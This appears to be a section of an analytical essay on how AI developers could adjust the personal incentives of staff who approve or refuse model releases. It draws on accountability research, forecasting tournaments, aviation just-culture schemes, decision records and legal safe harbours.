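A self-interested officer refuses a release when the probability that it is unsafe exceeds b/(b + K), where b is what the officer personally loses from a false refusal and K is what they lose from a false approval. An AI developer that thinks its officers are too strict can lower K for those who decided carefully, or raise b for those who refused without good reason. It can also give officers better evidence or change who has to agree. Other industries have tried most of these changes, but no one seems to have published measurements of how any of them affects AI releases.

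### Judging the process or the outcome

Under outcome accountability, an officer answers for what a model does after its release. Under process accountability, they answer for how they decided, so they face little penalty for a harmful release if they weighed the evidence properly. Process accountability therefore lowers K, the officer's penalty for a harmful release, but only for careful officers.

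Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that having to explain a judgement makes people think more self-critically only under certain conditions. People must know that they will have to explain themselves before they form an opinion. Their audience should be well informed, care about accuracy and be more interested in their reasoning than in the result. They also shouldn't know the audience's view, as an officer does when the chief executive has already announced a launch date, because people who know it tend to adopt it.

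Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked people to judge other people's attitudes and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Those who expected to explain their method, a form of process accountability, gave better-calibrated estimates, meaning that answers they called 70% likely were right closer to 70% of the time. The researchers compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, which adds pressure but no advice. In other experiments, process accountability made people less likely to stick with a failing project because of what they had already spent on it. A developer that has spent heavily on training a model could be tempted to stick with it for the same reason.

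Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, doubt that these results apply to real organisations. Participants in the experiments usually didn't know which methods their questioner would approve of, so they had to consider every possible objection. Employees usually do know, because their organisation has written procedures, and they can follow a bad procedure without thinking. Experimenters also tended to interview the participants who were accountable for their process, but only score or pay those who were accountable for their outcomes. The interviewed participants may have tried harder because they felt respected.

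Later studies have been less favourable to process accountability. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgements from several clues. Process accountability helped when each clue counted separately, but the advantage disappeared when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. Release decisions are more like the second case, since a model's skill at finding software flaws matters much more if its filters are weak. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* found no effect on either outcome. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* tested an accountability scheme in a large company on 3,266 managers who rated 17,149 employees, and found no evidence that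 it narrowed racial gaps in the ratings.

#### A forecasting tournament

The best evidence for outcome accountability comes from *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017). For ten months, 1,850 people estimated the probability of world events, such as North Korea testing a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned them to be judged on their accuracy, their reasoning or both equally. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2.

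| What the forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Equivalent chance given to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% |
| Both | 0.297 | 61% |
| Reasoning | 0.330 | 59% |

The last column shows the answer someone would have to give every time, on questions with two possible answers, to earn that score. The difference between the first and last groups was small (0.23 standard deviations) but grew over time. A separate group that wasn't held accountable scored much worse, at 0.411, though its members had less training and the researchers hadn't matched them well with the others.

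A release officer can't learn from outcomes as these forecasters did. The forecasters could answer up to 137 questions and received an accuracy score about three times a month. Suppose a careful officer releases 20 models that each have a 0.5% chance of causing serious harm, and a reckless officer releases 20 that each have a 2% chance. About a tenth of such careful officers would have at least one release that caused serious harm, while about two-thirds of the reckless ones would have none.

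The Brier score also penalises both exaggerating and underestimating a danger, whereas the public mostly blames officers for harmful releases. A developer could use it to score its officers' forecasts of more common events. Before a release, for example, officers could estimate the chance that outsiders will get past the model's filters within 30 days, and an officer who always predicted trouble would score badly.

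This would improve the evidence without changing K or b much, but officers could still cheat. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, warn that managers could raise their scores by choosing easy questions or counting mistakes as "almost right". They cite managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth, because they earned bonuses only if profits rose each year. Someone other than the officer should therefore choose the questions. Nobody can score a forecast of what a model would do after release if the developer never releases it, so this method works best for officers who approve at least some models.

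### Whether process review becomes paperwork

The usual objection to process accountability is that it rewards people for looking careful. Tetlock and Mellers describe critics who fear that employees will focus on convincing superiors that they are rigorous, and that a display of procedure will protect the organisation from awkward questions. Some bankers and mental health staff say they already write records mainly to protect themselves.

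The tournament shows how easily this could happen. Half of each forecaster's process score came from measures such as how often they updated their forecasts and how many links they put in their explanations. In earlier years, more accurate forecasters had done more of these things. But anyone can add links without reading them, so the number of links would be a worse measure of care once people knew it earned them points. Chang and colleagues didn't tell the forecasters exactly what they were counting, but a developer could hardly keep that from its own officers for long.

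The other half of the score was harder to fake because other trained forecasters rated how useful each explanation was to them. Forecasters who were held accountable for their reasoning did more to improve other people's predictions. A developer might therefore accept slightly less accurate officers if colleagues learned from their records. It could also ask a new officer to reach a decision from the record alone, and treat the record as inadequate if the officer couldn't.

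One compromise is to judge officers on both process and outcomes, which worked fairly well in the tournament. But Patil and colleagues warn that people with two competing goals sometimes concentrate on one and neglect the other. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that answering to too many overseers can cause "analysis paralysis" in governments. A release officer who answers to a chief executive, a board, several regulators and the press could have the same problem.

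Outsiders may also refuse to accept a good process as a defence. Patil and colleagues describe a study in which people preferred to judge a group by its results if they distrusted it. American liberals wanted this for corporate managers, and conservatives wanted it for public school teachers. When participants learned that members of a group had cheated to improve their results, those who already distrusted the group wanted to judge it even more strictly by results. Many people distrust AI companies, so a company that cleared its own officer after a disaster would probably do little to reduce public blame. Clearance by an independent reviewer might reduce it more.

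### Decision records with a named owner

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a record that an independent reviewer could use. For every consequential decision, the developer would write down who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. The challenge must come before the decision, from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the release going ahead.

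An outside supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would read a summary. Challengers' names would stay confidential so that junior staff could object safely, but the summary would name any decision owner who overrode a warning. After a serious harm or signs of a faulty process, reviewers would check whether the owner disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and did not retaliate against the challenger. This review would lower K for an owner who had done all four and raise it for one who had ignored a warning without giving a reason. An early challenge could also improve the evidence.

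Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a reviewer who punishes reasonable decisions will encourage deciders to act like a surgeon who refuses very sick patients to keep his death rate low. They also admit that judging how a decision was made reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The developer can defeat the purpose of the record by adding objections after the decision, when the objections can no longer affect it. Officers might also write down as little as possible, as people feared security chiefs would after the SolarWinds case.

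The proposal has a larger gap, because the review starts only after a harm or a sign of process failure. A developer that wrongly withheld a model would rarely have either, so its officer could expect to avoid review. The record would make releasing a model less risky for careful officers, but withholding it would usually still be the safer choice for them.

Nobody has tested the proposal at an AI developer. The evidence for it consists mostly of fifty older arrangements, from referees to flight recorders, which Rosenbacke and colleagues describe as principles rather than proof. Three of the four researchers disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review.

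### One release and two reviews

An officer can learn opposite lessons from the same release, depending on how the developer reviews it. Suppose the officer approves the flaw-finding model at an estimated risk of 0.6%, below the right threshold of 1%. The record includes a tester's warning that the filters missed some reworded requests, and the officer's reply that engineers had retrained the filters and the new version had caught nearly all such requests in a second test. Criminals then find a wording that nobody had tried and use the model to break into a hospital's records.

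In an outcome review, the developer checks whether the model helped the criminals. It did, and a tester had warned about the filters, so the developer dismisses the officer. The next officer has seen this happen and expects to lose 9.9 from a harmful release and only 0.01 from a refusal, so she refuses any model with a risk above about 0.1%. The next model has an estimated risk of 0.7%, even after the developer has allowed for what it learned about its filters. The officer refuses it, and the public loses an expected 0.3.

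In a record review, reviewers check whether the estimate was reasonable on the evidence available at the time and whether the officer dealt with the warning. They clear the officer and tell the engineers to test a wider range of wordings. If officers come to expect reviewers to wrongly condemn only one careful decision in ten, a careful officer's expected loss after a harmful release falls from 9.9 to 0.99. The threshold then rises to 1%, and the officer releases the next model.

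If the officer had instead ignored the tester, the reviewers should condemn the decision. If they catch eight careless decisions in ten, a careless officer expects to lose 7.92 after a harmful release, eight times as much as a careful one. Under the outcome review, both would lose 9.9, so an officer would gain from being careful only if care made the harm less likely.

These results hold only if reviewers can ignore the break-in. If the outcome sways them into condemning half of all careful decisions, the expected loss is 4.95 and the threshold is only about 0.2%, so the officer would refuse the next model after all. Telling reviewers to beware of hindsight probably won't be enough, since a similar warning made almost no difference in the drawbridge experiment. A developer could instead have reviewers grade a random sample of decisions within a few weeks, before most of the outcomes are known.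 Including refusals in the sample would also help close the gap in Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal.

### Protecting people who report mistakes

Airlines and aviation regulators have tried to limit blame for a different reason. They want to find out about mistakes before anyone is killed. Under what the industry calls a "just culture", people aren't punished for honest mistakes that are reasonable given their training and experience, but are still punished for gross negligence and deliberate violations. European law has used roughly this definition since 2014.

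NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others since 1976, and it removes their names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the US aviation regulator. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

Denmark provides some of the clearest evidence that such protection increases reporting. After a 2001 law protected people who reported aviation incidents, the Danish air traffic control company Naviair received 980 reports from controllers in a year, compared with 15 the year before. In the Netherlands, by contrast, controllers' incident reports fell by about half after prosecutors charged the controllers involved in a 1998 incident in Amsterdam, according to the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. A Delta Air Lines jet had to abandon its take-off because another aircraft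 was crossing the runway, but it stopped in time.

More reports don't prove that flying became safer. Controllers may have reported many trivial problems, and the Danish company was also encouraging them to report. But when reports are protected, an organisation can at least learn about a problem while it is still small. At an AI developer, just culture would lower K for engineers and testers, and so improve the evidence that reaches the release officer. It would help release officers less, because everyone already knows who approved a model that caused a disaster.

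Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to protect staff from retaliation if they report a possible breach of the policy, and to update its board on such reports every quarter. It also bars the company from using agreements with employees to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These rules mainly help people who report someone else's breach. Unlike the aviation schemes, they don't promise leniency to people who admit their own mistakes, such as a tester who misread a result.

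Just culture depends on telling an honest mistake from gross negligence, and the people who decide this usually know how badly things turned out. Dekker argues that who draws this line matters more than where an organisation draws it. If a manager who wanted the release decides whether a tester was negligent, the tester has little protection. The line is also harder to draw in AI than in aviation, which has detailed procedures and decades of experience to compare a mistake with.

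### Making false refusals visible

Even a perfect review of harmful releases doesn't help people who never received a useful model. A developer has to raise b for unjustified refusals to release if it wants officers to consider those people.

The simplest method is to require a written estimate of how much benefit the public would lose from a delay. In the earlier example of a six-month delay, the officer would have to state that the public loses up to a quarter of the model's benefit, and explain what the developer will learn from waiting. For the flaw-finding model, the estimate should include the harm to hospitals that can't find their own flaws, not the developer's lost sales. Sales staff have a reason to exaggerate the benefit, so someone else should prepare the estimate.

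A developer that plans to restrict access anyway can get better evidence about benefits by choosing users by lottery. If 300 suitable hospitals apply to use the model and the developer can safely supervise only 100, it could draw the 100 at random and later compare how many flaws the hospitals with and without access had fixed. Oregon used a lottery in 2008 to choose who could apply for its public health insurance, which let researchers measure what insurance did for people. A lottery would be a bad way to choose if some hospitals were in much more danger than others.

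A restriction could also expire on a fixed date unless someone gives a reason to renew it, so the officer couldn't prolong a delay by doing nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest something similar for their outside supervisor, who could order a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend. The supervisor would also change the voting rule, because a release would need one more person not to object. If an officer approves 80% of safe models and the supervisor independently stops 10% of those, only 72% of safe models reach the public.

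Expiry dates on restrictions can push people into hasty approvals, as the FDA's review deadlines seem to have done. A developer could reduce this danger by letting officers renew a restriction easily as long as they explain why. Anthropic made the end of its November 2026 pause conditional on better misuse filters, which is different from setting a date on which someone must justify continuing.

Finally, reviewers could examine a sample of withheld models a year later. They would have to judge the record here too, because most models that an officer rightly refuses to release over a 2% risk of harm would have done no harm. If a rival had released a similar model, the reviewers could learn something about the withheld model's dangers and benefits, although the rival's safeguards might have been better.

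Anthropic's required risk-benefit determination does only a little to hold the company's leaders to account for being too cautious. It makes them consider benefits, but it covers models that Anthropic has released and some that it uses internally, so a withheld model can fall outside it. Version 3.4 of the policy doesn't require Anthropic to estimate the losses from a delay, set an expiry date on a restriction or review a decision to withhold a model.

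A developer also has to know which mistake its officers are making before correcting it. Either raising b tenfold or cutting K to a tenth moves the frightened officer to the right threshold, but doing both moves the officer far past it.

| What the developer changes | b | K | Officer's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| Careful officers expect a tenth of the blame | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1% |
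| Unjustified refusals cost ten times as much | 0.1 | 9.9 | 1% |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.99 | 9% |

With both changes, the frightened officer has the same threshold as the executive who earned rewards for launches. Many AI executives probably already resemble that executive. At their companies, publicising the harm from delay could worsen the problem of too many releases.

### Fixed thresholds and safe harbours

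A developer can also decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and promise not to punish anyone who stays within that limit. If the limit is 1%, an officer who releases a model at 0.6% risk has little to fear, while one who releases at 2% faces the full K. The limit also gives an officer who refuses at 2% a reason to offer impatient colleagues, as Anthropic's old pledge to pause did, which lowers b when refusing is right. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading when prices fall by a preset amount, so nobody has to make that decision in a panic.

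Officers would then have a strong reason to bring their estimates under the limit. A few optimistic assumptions might lower a model's estimated risk from 1.3% to 0.9%. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a fixed rule still leaves room for judgement, because somebody has to define and measure its trigger. They propose that an outside supervisor check whether the developer has met its conditions and publish any exceptions. At a minimum, someone other than the person who wants to release the model should estimate its risk.

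A safe harbour similarly shields people from legal liability if they meet certain conditions. Company law already does something like this for managers who make honest business decisions. A safe harbour caps the part of K that comes from lawsuits, but can't stop a newspaper or an employer from blaming an officer.

Several American states have considered a legal safe harbour for doctors who follow approved guidelines, but it may have little effect. Kachalia and colleagues (2014) reviewed 266 malpractice claims in Oregon and estimated that a safe harbour would have changed the result in the doctor's favour in only about 1% of them. Often no guideline applied, or the doctor hadn't followed it. AI developers have far fewer settled standards than doctors, so a similar safe harbour might protect very few careful officers.

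An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have created a safe harbour for AI developers. Private organisations approved by the state's attorney general would have certified AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained some legal protection if people sued over injuries or damaged property. Legislators later changed the bill, so this version is an example of a safe harbour, not a guide to California law. It would have protected companies, whose fear of lawsuits affects officers only indirectly. Certifiers that depend on developers' fees could also compete for business by being lenient.

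The main objection to safe harbours is that they protect careless approvals along with careful ones. An officer could complete every required test, release a model despite private doubts about it, and be safe from liability. Legislators can reduce this risk by withdrawing the protection from anyone who hides a warning or acts with gross negligence. They can also keep the company liable while protecting the individual officer, so that victims can still receive compensation and the company has a financial reason to prevent harm.

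A cap on K is most dangerous when the possible harm is enormous. In the earlier catastrophe example, the officer's threshold of about 0.1% was already roughly a thousand times too high. A safe harbour that cut the officer's K from 10 to 1 would raise that threshold another tenfold, to about 1%. Legislators who want to protect officers from blame for ordinary accidents should therefore exclude catastrophic risks from the protection, or require much stronger evidence of safety before it applies.
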